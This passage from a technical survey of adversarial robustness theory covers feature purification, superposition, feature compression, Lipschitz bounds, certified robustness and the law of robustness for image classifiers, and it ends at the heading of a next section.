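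A larger $p$ also made networks more robust when classifying MNIST digits as odd or even. The neurons did not learn individual digits in this task, so the theory does not fully explain the gain.

### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analysed both ordinary and adversarial training. In their model, each input combines only about $k$ of $d$ perpendicular patterns, plus noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum over the patterns present.

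After ordinary training, many neurons each respond strongly to one pattern, but their weights also contain a tiny amount of nearly all the others, which the paper calls a dense mixture. This mixture arises because each gradient step also moves the weights slightly towards the average correlation between inputs and labels. It hardly matters on ordinary inputs, which contain few patterns, but an attacker can add a little of every pattern at once, and the small responses add up. Robust accuracy is close to zero even with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights, so overfitting is not the cause.

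Adversarial training removes most of the mixture and leaves the rest of each neuron's weights almost unchanged. The network then resists nearly all changes of the same size, even though it trained against only a one-step gradient attack. Mądry and colleagues found that real networks trained on one-step examples can remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks. The proven gain is also small, because with inputs of length about 1, changes of size $1/k^{0.5+10c}$ break the ordinary network, where $c$ is a small constant, and this is only slightly below the $1/\sqrt k$ that limits every classifier.

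On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised a ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to over 42% but barely changed the direction of most neurons' weights. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that adversarial training did not make networks learn the complex features they had ignored.

### How far the theorems reach

| Theorem | Network | Data | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | few, nearly perpendicular inputs | gradient flow, in the limit | fragile on training inputs |
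| Frei and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | nearly perpendicular clusters | gradient flow, in the limit | accurate but fragile on new inputs |
| Shah and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | one linear and one three-slab coordinate, plus noise | a fixed number of steps | relies on the linear coordinate |
| Min and Vidal, 2025 | two layers, polynomial ReLU | clusters with perpendicular centres | gradient flow | optimally robust |
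| Allen-Zhu and Li | two layers, ReLU, biases set by a schedule | sparse combinations of patterns | polynomially many steps or more | fragile, then robust after adversarial training |

All of these theorems concern two-layer networks, while a WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers. The limit in the first two theorems is also far beyond where normal training stops. To approach that limit, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, raising the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps because the gradients had become small.

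Theorists have since extended the analysis of adversarial training to other architectures. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a task from labelled examples in their input. It gives conditions under which gradient flow on the adversarial loss approaches the best possible robust performance. The theorem makes the problem convex by fixing the first layer and training only the last, so it does not show how adversarial training changes learned features.

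Photographs do not form perpendicular clusters in pixel space, but the features a trained network computes from them may come closer. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use such structure to seek provable robustness in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. Robustness to changes in these features protects against changes to pixels only if the network that computes the features does not amplify those pixel changes too much.

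## Features that share directions: superposition and compression

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, ordinary training leaves each neuron with faint responses to irrelevant patterns, and an attacker adds those responses up. Superposition is another possible source of such responses. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that the layer represents as a direction in its activation space. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add the condition that a decoder can recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

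### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a layer with two dimensions can hold three features if their directions $v_1, v_2, v_3$ are 120° apart. If the features have the values $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the layer's activation is $h = x_1v_1 + x_2v_2 + x_3v_3$. The next layer reads feature 1 by projecting $h$ onto $v_1$. The cosine of 120° is $-\tfrac12$, so the reading is

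$$v_1 \cdot h = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3.$$

The last two terms are interference. On an input with only the first feature, $x = (1, 0, 0)$, the three readings are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which recovers all three values exactly. Sharing directions therefore causes little error if the features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs.

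An attacker can raise the reading of feature 1 by 0.1 without changing feature 1 itself, by lowering each of the other two features by 0.1. Also raising feature 1 by 0.1 brings the total increase to 0.2, twice as much as without interference. With an ℓ2 budget, the best change is proportional to $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and moves the reading $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$ times as far as it could move without interference. More generally, if $n$ features of unit length are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, this factor is $\sqrt{n/m}$. As in the linearity hypothesis, many small contributions with coordinated signs add up, but here they come from overlaps between features.

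The factor grows slowly and is only about 1.4 for a ResNet-18, which classifies images into 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that the effect compounds because an attacker can exploit the overlaps in every layer in turn.

### Interventions in toy models

Elhage and colleagues first linked superposition to adversarial vulnerability in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their network compresses a list of sparse features $x$ to $h = Wx$ and reconstructs it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. They allowed changes to the input 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, $n/m$. This roughly matches the algebra, since an output that moves $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far adds $n/m$ times as much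 squared error. They noted that the weakness might remain even with unlimited data, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features, but they hesitated to say how much it matters in practice.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment by training 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They varied the sparsity of the data because sparser data leads to more superposition. Vulnerability to Elhage and colleagues' attack had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of features per dimension. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, so it also depends on how features are arranged.

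They then tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. The mean overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network they examined as in the robust one. But this does not establish that less overlap made the networks robust. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the experiment with 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, even where the ordinary network kept all 100. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the attack budget works out to about 1, several times the largest value a weak feature could take. Dropping features that an attacker can overwrite would make a network more robust even if no directions overlapped, with lower superposition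 as a by-product.

### A task with an exact answer

Reconstruction has no labels, so increasing the error in these models does not by itself produce an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a classification task in which they could compute the correct label after any change to the input. The input $x$ lists evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input to $h = W_e x$, which has $m < k$ dimensions, and scores class $c$ by projecting $h$ onto a class direction $w_c$.

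Suppose a network represents four classes in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 3 pointing in opposite directions and classes 2 and 4 doing the same. If $x_i$ is the evidence for class $i$, the score of class 1 is $x_1 - x_3$ and the score of class 2 is $x_2 - x_4$. An input with evidence $(0.6, 0.5, 0, 0)$ belongs to class 1. If an attacker changes the evidence to $(0.56, 0.54, 0.04, 0)$, class 1 still has the most evidence, but its score is 0.52 and the score of class 2 is 0.54, so the network misclassifies the input as class 2.

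For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$ with an ℓ2 budget, the best change is proportional to

$$W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, compared with about 0 for random directions. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network and would hold even if no features overlapped.

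Varying the overlap gives better evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues set $m = k$, the network learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attacks at any budget produced an adversarial example, because every change that altered the prediction also altered the correct label. With $m$ fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

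They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. This holds in the settings they tested but not for every arrangement, because interference does harm only when it affects the competing classes unequally. With three classes 120° apart in two dimensions, the score for class $j$, which has evidence $x_j$, is $\tfrac32 x_j$ minus half the total evidence. The total is the same for all three classes, so the class with the most evidence always scores highest, and the network has no adversarial examples.

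### Which attacks transfer

Rotating all the class directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the formula gives the same attack. Stevinson and colleagues therefore predicted that attacks transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. They controlled the arrangement through correlations in the training data and, under each condition, tested 45 pairs of networks that differed only in random seed.

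| Correlations between classes in the data | Arrangement across networks | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| none | varies freely | 5% |
| within pairs of classes | partly fixed | 33% |
| across all classes, in a ring | nearly identical | 98% |

Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn the same non-robust features. In the uncorrelated condition, all the networks learned to use the same evidence for the same classes, yet almost no attacks transferred. So shared features are not always enough for transfer, which can also depend on how the networks store those features.

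### Tests on image networks

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer inserted before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how much the scores of the classes not involved would rise or fall, then correlated these predictions with the effect of the pixel changes. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for attacks with a budget of 2/255.

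| Dimensions for the ten classes | Standard accuracy | Mean overlap of class directions | Correlation with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The correlation describes the pattern of an attack, not how small a change is enough for it to succeed. It is high if the attack moves the activation roughly along $w_t - w_s$, and a two-dimensional layer offers few other directions. The last row is more informative because attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions for ten classes, but the overlaps explained little about them. In the toy task, having enough dimensions had eliminated adversarial examples. The remaining vulnerability comes either from superposition in earlier layers, which this test does not measure, or from other causes.

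A network can also compress its features without a narrow layer. As Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the activations' variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. Because the features in such a network can't be counted directly, they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned directions. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. This would also happen if adversarial training made the network discard detail, as in Elimadi's experiment.

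PGD attacks raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, while one-step attacks raised it only to 128. We would expect the PGD increase if attackers activate many interfering features, but an autoencoder may also need more directions to represent any activation unlike those it trained on.

### Whether less superposition buys robustness

Adversarial examples can occur without superposition. The tilted linear classifiers described earlier have as few as two inputs and one output, so they don't need to represent more features than they have dimensions, yet a small change to the input still makes them misclassify it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition can be enough to cause adversarial examples, and expect it to matter most where capacity is scarce.

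No experiment has yet reduced superposition directly in realistic networks and then measured robustness. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this. Adversarial training is a poor substitute because it changes much else and doesn't move superposition in a consistent direction. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference. By this measure, adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was hard for the network's size, but the network could expand its set of features when the task was easy, so a robust network doesn't have to hold fewer features.

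Research on compressing networks to save computation has not settled the question either. Some studies found that compression helps robustness, and others that the effect depends on the type and degree of compression, according to *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) by Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues. The paper also shows that concentrating a network's computation in a few neurons or directions can reduce robustness by making those directions highly sensitive, which an attacker can exploit.

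### The feature-compression theorem

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) use "compression" in a different sense in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*. In their account, an input differs from other classes in many directions, but the network bases its decision on only a small part of the difference. They compare such a network with a classifier that picks the class of the nearest training example.

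Their first theorem has $d$ training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$, each a class of its own, with $d$ independent standard normal coordinates. It assumes a linear network that gives every training input a score of exactly 1 for its own class and exactly 0 for all others. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Any two inputs are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so the nearest-example classifier withstands changes of about $\sqrt{d/2}$. For $d = 3{,}072$, that is 39.
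2. Put the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$. The network must compute $X^{-1}x$, since this is the only linear function with the required scores.
3. Write $X = QR$, where $Q$ only rotates or reflects the space and $R$ has zeros below its diagonal. In the rotated coordinates, the last entry of $x_d$ is $R_{d,d}$, the part of $x_d$ that is perpendicular to all the other inputs. It has a typical size of 1, although $x_d$ has length $\sqrt d$.
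4. The inverse of $R$ also has zeros below its diagonal, so the scores of the last two classes depend only on the last two rotated coordinates.
5. The attacker changes those two coordinates of $x_d$ to the values they have for $x_{d-1}$. The score of class $d$ falls from 1 to 0, and that of class $d-1$ rises from 0 to 1.

The last coordinate drops from $R_{d,d}$ to zero, and the one before it moves by the difference between two other entries of $R$. All three entries are typically around 1 in size, so the whole change has length about 2, however large $d$ is. The network is therefore only about $1/\sqrt d$ as robust as the nearest-example classifier. Random networks are fragile on the same scale, but this network's weights depend entirely on the data.

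Most of the vulnerability comes from requiring scores of exactly 0. To score 0 on $d-1$ other inputs, the weights for a class must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves a single direction. A network can classify accurately without meeting this requirement. Random inputs are almost perpendicular, so a linear network with weights $x_j/d$ for class $j$ gives each training input a score near 1 for its own class and near 0 for the others. With $d = 3{,}072$, it would classify essentially all of them correctly and withstand changes of about $\sqrt{d/2}$, as much as the nearest-example classifier. Its weights are also about 55 times smaller than those of the exact-zero network, and gradient training on the usual classification loss tends to favour small weights.

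The comparison also shows how this explanation differs from superposition. The fragile network has as many dimensions as classes and no interference between classes on its training inputs. It is fragile because it cancels the interference completely, while the robust network leaves a little.

Another theorem covers $2^d$ inputs of the form $x = Az$, where $A$ is a random matrix, each entry of $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the last entry is the label. Inputs from different classes are at least a constant times $\sqrt d$ apart, but a linear network that outputs exactly the label again relies on one direction, and a change of constant size flips its output. Gao and colleagues tested this by training linear networks on a rescaled version of the data with $d = 12$. In the 18 accurate networks that had learned roughly the predicted weights, robustness averaged 0.36 of the optimum, compared with the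 predicted 0.33.

### What the non-linear case assumes

For non-linear networks, Gao and colleagues assume that the network is nearly linear around the input. To get the $\sqrt d$ gap, they also model the gradients and the difference between the two classes as independent random vectors. Such vectors are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so Gao and colleagues are assuming the misalignment that a theory of fragility has to explain.

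They then compare two paths from an input to a different prediction. One goes straight to the nearest example of another class, at distance $L$, and the other follows the gradient. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the ratio of the path lengths is

$$\frac{\text{length of attack}}{L} \approx \text{average of } |\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the straight path, provided that the cosine keeps the same sign. This is Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting in a form that also applies to curved boundaries.

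To test this on MNIST, they erased part of a 7 until it became a 1 and treated half the distance between the two images as the best possible robustness. For five digits, the attack needed between 0.25 and 0.82 of that distance, and the prediction from the gradients was within 0.1 of the measured value for four of them. For four ImageNet photographs of dogs, the attack needed 0.06 to 0.08 and the prediction was 0.03 to 0.08. These results support the link between angle and fragility but not the $1/\sqrt d$ scale, which would be 0.036 for MNIST.

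The theorems show that a network's robustness "can be only" $1/\sqrt d$ of the optimum, as Gao and colleagues write in their abstract. The theorems do not show that trained networks in general are that fragile, or that compression comes before every other cause. To call compression the "root cause", one would have to explain why training produces gradients at such a large angle to the difference between classes. In the linear theorem, that angle follows from the exact scores, and in the non-linear one, it follows from the random model. A short version from March 2026 has the more accurate title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

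## How large a network must be to be smooth: Lipschitz constants and the law of robustness

A network is easy to fool if a small change to its input can change its output a lot. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the greatest rate at which the output can change anywhere in the input space. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* that a small network cannot fit noisy labels while keeping this constant low. If they are right, some networks are fragile because they have too few parameters, however they are trained.

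### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

Suppose a network computes one score per class, and its vector of scores has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ in the ℓ2 norm. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, the score vector moves by at most $Lr$. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, $Lr/\sqrt2$ each, so the gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$. If the top score leads the next by a margin $M$, the prediction therefore cannot change within a distance of

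$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. One is designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and its prediction is guaranteed not to change within a radius of about 0.24, so its score margin is about 0.34. The other, an ordinary ResNet-56, has a score margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 changes its prediction. Its Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least $10.2/(\sqrt2 \times 0.07) \approx 100$. A large score margin protects a prediction only if the Lipschitz constant is small enough. Even within the guaranteed radius, the prediction may be wrong, because the guarantee covers only its stability.

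### Why the constant is hard to find

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. A ReLU layer has a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network, but the bound is often very loose. For example, if one layer stretches only the first coordinate by 10 and the next stretches only the second coordinate by 10, the product is 100, but no input is stretched by more than 10.

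The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most leads into the direction that the next layer stretches most. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) analysed an idealised network in which each layer stretches one random direction far more than all others. Each activation layer then multiplies the overestimate by about $\pi$, so the product is about 100 times too large for a network with five linear layers and four activation layers between them. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly does not exist. The slope of a ReLU network depends on which neurons are active, and 100 hidden neurons can have up to $2^{100}$ combinations.

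It takes less computation to measure the slope at each training image and take the largest value. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, did this for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and got a value about 40 orders of magnitude below the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. In a two-dimensional example where they could search the whole input space, the steepest slope was 144, compared with 136 at the training points and 389 for the product. The largest slope at the training points is probably much closer to the truth than the product is, but it is a lower bound. It can't guarantee a safe radius, because the network may be steeper at inputs that weren't measured.

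Even the product is unavailable for transformers, because their attention layers multiply the input by itself and so have no upper limit on their slope. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guaranteed radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Networks built to have a small constant

Engineers can avoid the estimation problem by using only layers that never increase distances. The product bound is then 1, and training only has to enlarge the score margins. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built such networks from rotations and reflections, shifts of features between neighbouring image positions, and an activation function that takes the absolute value of some coordinates. The table gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a network classifies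 correctly with a guaranteed radius at least that large.

| Parameters | Synthetic training images | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

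On ImageNet, a version with 2 billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, and another trained for larger changes reached 22.4% at a radius of 1. A better attack can't lower these figures if the program that computes them is correct. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

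### One neuron per example

The conjecture of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj concerns two-layer networks with $m$ neurons. The $n$ training inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and a coin toss decides whether each label is $+1$ or $-1$. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits the labels satisfies

$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \ge c\sqrt{\frac nm}$$

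for some constant $c$, whatever its weights.

With 50,000 inputs in 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, $n/d \approx 16$ neurons are enough to fit the labels. By the conjecture, such a network would have a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt d \approx 55$. Reducing the constant to order 1 would take around 50,000 neurons, or one per example.

That many neurons are also enough, as this network shows:

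$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x - 0.9).$$

Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each neuron is active only near its own training input $x_i$, where it outputs the label $y_i$. On the sphere, the network's Lipschitz constant is 10 however large $n$ and $d$ are. The robust network that Vardi and colleagues compared with a fragile one has the same design.

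### The universal law and its proof

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any kind of model, including deep networks. Let $p$ be the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the model's mean squared error on the training set is below $\sigma^2$ by some amount $\gamma$, then with high probability

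$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has about $md$ parameters, which gives back $\sqrt{n/m}$. Fitting the labels takes about $n$ parameters, and fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof is easiest to follow for coin-toss labels and an exact fit:

1. Choose one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing the data.
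2. If the inputs satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, $f$ is nearly constant on them. The probability that $f(x)$ differs from its mean by at least $t$ is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, where $c$ depends on the distribution.
3. The mean is at least 1 away from either $+1$ or $-1$. So the probability that $f$ takes that value at a random input is at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$.
4. About half of the $n$ examples have that label. The probability that $f$ fits all of them is therefore about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, up to constants in the exponent.
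5. In a class of $N$ functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most $N$ times as large. A model with $p$ bounded parameters, each rounded to a fine grid, can represent about $e^p$ different functions, again ignoring logarithms. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

Solving the last condition for $L$ gives the law. The bound is close to the best possible, since a model can store all $n$ inputs and labels in $n(d+1)$ numbers and place a smooth bump over each input. Bubeck and Sellke showed that training a large network and then distilling it into a small one improves the bound for the small network by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one.

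### What it implies for MNIST

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million. But the images do not fill all 784 dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, in which case the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. They compared this with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

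This is a better match than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which gives 60,000 parameters. It is still weak support for the law, because the effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten. The experiments also measured robust accuracy on test images in the ℓ∞ norm, while the law concerns the fit to training data and the ℓ2 norm.

Bubeck and Sellke made the same estimate for ImageNet and got $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while networks trained for robustness at the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. They speculated that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. Hu and colleagues' largest network, with 2 billion parameters, is also below the estimated range.

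### What the law assumes

The labels must be noisy. Otherwise, a small model might contain a smooth function that fits every label, which would rule out any lower bound on model size. Benchmark image datasets have modest noise. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-used datasets is wrong. If 3.3% of $\pm1$ labels are flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.13. For a perfect fit, $\gamma = \sigma^2$, so the factor $\gamma/\sigma$ is about 0.36, compared with 1 for uniformly random labels.

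The law also requires the model to fit the training data more closely than the noise level, which it can do only by memorising some of the noise. It does not apply if training stops before that point, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping early helps adversarially trained networks in practice.

Isoperimetry is the concentration property behind the claims that adversarial examples are inevitable. The law of robustness also covers mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, for instance one per class. Real CIFAR-10 images concentrate much less than normally distributed data, so the full pixel count overestimates $d$, and nobody knows the right value.

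Finally, the weights may not be astronomically large. Step 5 counts distinguishable functions, and a single real number with unlimited digits could select from an endless list of them. Bubeck and Sellke showed that this can happen in a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter:

1. Divide the sphere into $2^d$ cells according to the signs of the coordinates. There are $2^{2^d}$ ways to assign a label of $+1$ or $-1$ to every cell.
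2. For each assignment, build a function that takes the assigned values except in thin strips between cells. Its Lipschitz constant is at most of order $d^{3/2}$.
3. Let the parameter be the position of a function in this list, which can be as large as $2^{2^d}$.

For up to $2^d/100$ random examples, some value of the parameter almost certainly labels at least three quarters of them correctly, because most examples are alone in their cells. The law would require a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with $d$. The network needs a very strange activation function, which Bubeck and Sellke could prove exists but could not write down.

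The law also applies to squared error, not classification. A classifier can lower its Lipschitz constant by shrinking all its scores, without changing any predictions, so a version for classifiers has to account for confidence. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that a classifier with fewer than about $nd$ parameters that fits its training data has either a large Lipschitz constant or low confidence in its predictions.

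### Other data distributions

Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any distribution on a bounded region. This is smaller than Bubeck and Sellke's bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$. They conclude that about $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data, and note that researchers have fitted CIFAR-10 robustly with about a million parameters. The weaker bound allows smaller smooth models but does not show that they exist.

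They also proved a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ on the Lipschitz constant for models of any size. If $n$ inputs lie in a bounded region, many have a neighbour within a distance of about $n^{-1/d}$. Noisy labels often differ between neighbours, so any function that fits them must be steep. The bound is weak for images. With $n = 50{,}000$ and ignoring constants, it is about 1.004 for $d = 3{,}072$ and 1.7 for $d = 20$. It becomes large only when the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension.

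Distributions that concentrate less sharply than the normal distribution fall between these two cases. Peter (2026) proved in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that the original law still holds for many of them when the model is not too complex relative to the number of examples. For more complex models, the bound falls to about $n\sqrt d/p$, and for some distributions this weakening is unavoidable. The law then requires only about $n\sqrt d$ parameters for a Lipschitz constant of order 1, instead of $nd$.

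### Why kinks settle the two-layer case

The three-layer counterexample left open whether the original conjecture holds for two-layer networks with unlimited weights. In July 2026, Shmalo, in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved it up to a logarithm for ReLU and every other continuous activation function made of straight pieces. For ReLU networks the bound is

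$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \ge c\,\gamma\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\log\big(C(m+1)nd/\gamma\big)}},$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants.

When the weights are unlimited, no finite grid covers the possible parameter settings, so the union over functions in step 5 fails. Shmalo therefore counted the functions that the network can compute instead of its parameter settings. A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and sloped on the other, so it adds a kink along that hyperplane. Shmalo first merged all neurons that share a hyperplane. For example, two neurons with output weights of $1{,}000{,}001$ and $-1{,}000{,}000$ on the same hyperplane become a single kink of size 1.

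At a typical point on the remaining hyperplane, no other kink is present, so nothing can cancel the change in slope. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ lies between $-L$ and $L$, so no kink can be larger than $2L$. Every smooth function in the class can therefore be written with bounded weights, even if its original weights were very large, and the counting argument applies again. The bound also holds with the number of distinct kinks in place of $m$, so duplicate neurons do not make a network smoother.

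Because smooth activation functions have no kinks, two nearly identical neurons with huge weights of opposite sign can almost cancel everywhere. The function that remains changes slowly, so a small Lipschitz constant does not limit the size of the weights. For these activations, Shmalo proved related bounds only for very narrow networks or limited dimensions, and the general conjecture remains open.

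### From training data to new data

All of these laws concern the training data. A robust classifier also has to withstand attacks on new inputs, and Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two "a fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied it for squared error. If a function fits its training labels to within $\sigma^2-\gamma$ and the attacker may move inputs by a distance $\rho$, the attacked training error is at most

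$$\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\gamma} + L\rho\right)^2.$$

No function can have an expected error below $\sigma^2$ on new data, with or without an attack. A smooth function that fits the noise therefore has a higher attacked error on new data than on training data. This gap can occur only in a class of functions rich enough to fit noise, which again gives a lower bound on $L$. For the class as a whole, the bound is still of order $n^{1/d}$. Among functions with low attacked error, the bound also depends on $\rho$ and on the limit placed on that error. Neither bound involves the number of parameters.

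This connects the two problems only loosely. The gap comes from memorised noise and exists even when $\rho = 0$, so the argument does not explain why networks do so much worse on attacked test images than on unmodified ones.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) addressed that question more directly in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult*, proving that a ReLU network of moderate size can classify any well-separated training set correctly under every permitted change. But for some well-separated classes, every network whose size is not exponential in $d$ misclassifies at least a constant share of new inputs under attack. This holds even for some classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly, because that boundary may pass too close to the data.

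The proof is a counting argument: a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many small, well-separated regions, and networks with few parameters can produce only a tiny fraction of the ways to label them. Some classification problems therefore require enormous networks, but classifying photographs may not be one of them. If the data lie on a manifold with $k$ dimensions, a network whose size is exponential in $k$ is enough, and in the worst case that size is also necessary. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that a CIFAR-10 class has about 20 dimensions, which would require a much smaller network than the 3,072 dimensions of the full pixel space, but the constants matter too much to turn this estimate into a parameter count.

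### Why large networks remain vulnerable

The laws give a minimum size for smooth networks, but a network above that size can still be steep. Vardi and colleagues' fragile and robust networks have the same number of neurons, and a WideResNet-28-10 has the same number of parameters whether its training is ordinary or adversarial. A lack of parameters therefore can't explain the difference in robustness in either case.

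Khromov and Singh found that under ordinary training, once networks were wide enough to fit their training data, making them wider lowered both the local estimate of their Lipschitz constant and the product of their layers' Lipschitz constants. But this doesn't make large networks robust, since ordinary training encourages smoothness only where it helps to fit the labels.

The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, while an attacker needs a steep slope near a particular image. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data even though its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function could be steep only near a few training points. Attacks on real networks succeed on almost every test image, so these networks must be sensitive in far more places than the law requires.

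A network that is both large and smooth can still have low certified accuracy on new images. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million if all 3,072 dimensions are counted, which is probably far more than the law requires for real photographs. Hu and colleagues' network with 256 million parameters exceeds this and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Trained without synthetic images, it had a certified accuracy of only 43.3% at a radius of 0.42, lower than the version with a quarter of the parameters. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding synthetic images raised the same network's certified accuracy to 54.9%.

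## How many examples robust learning needs

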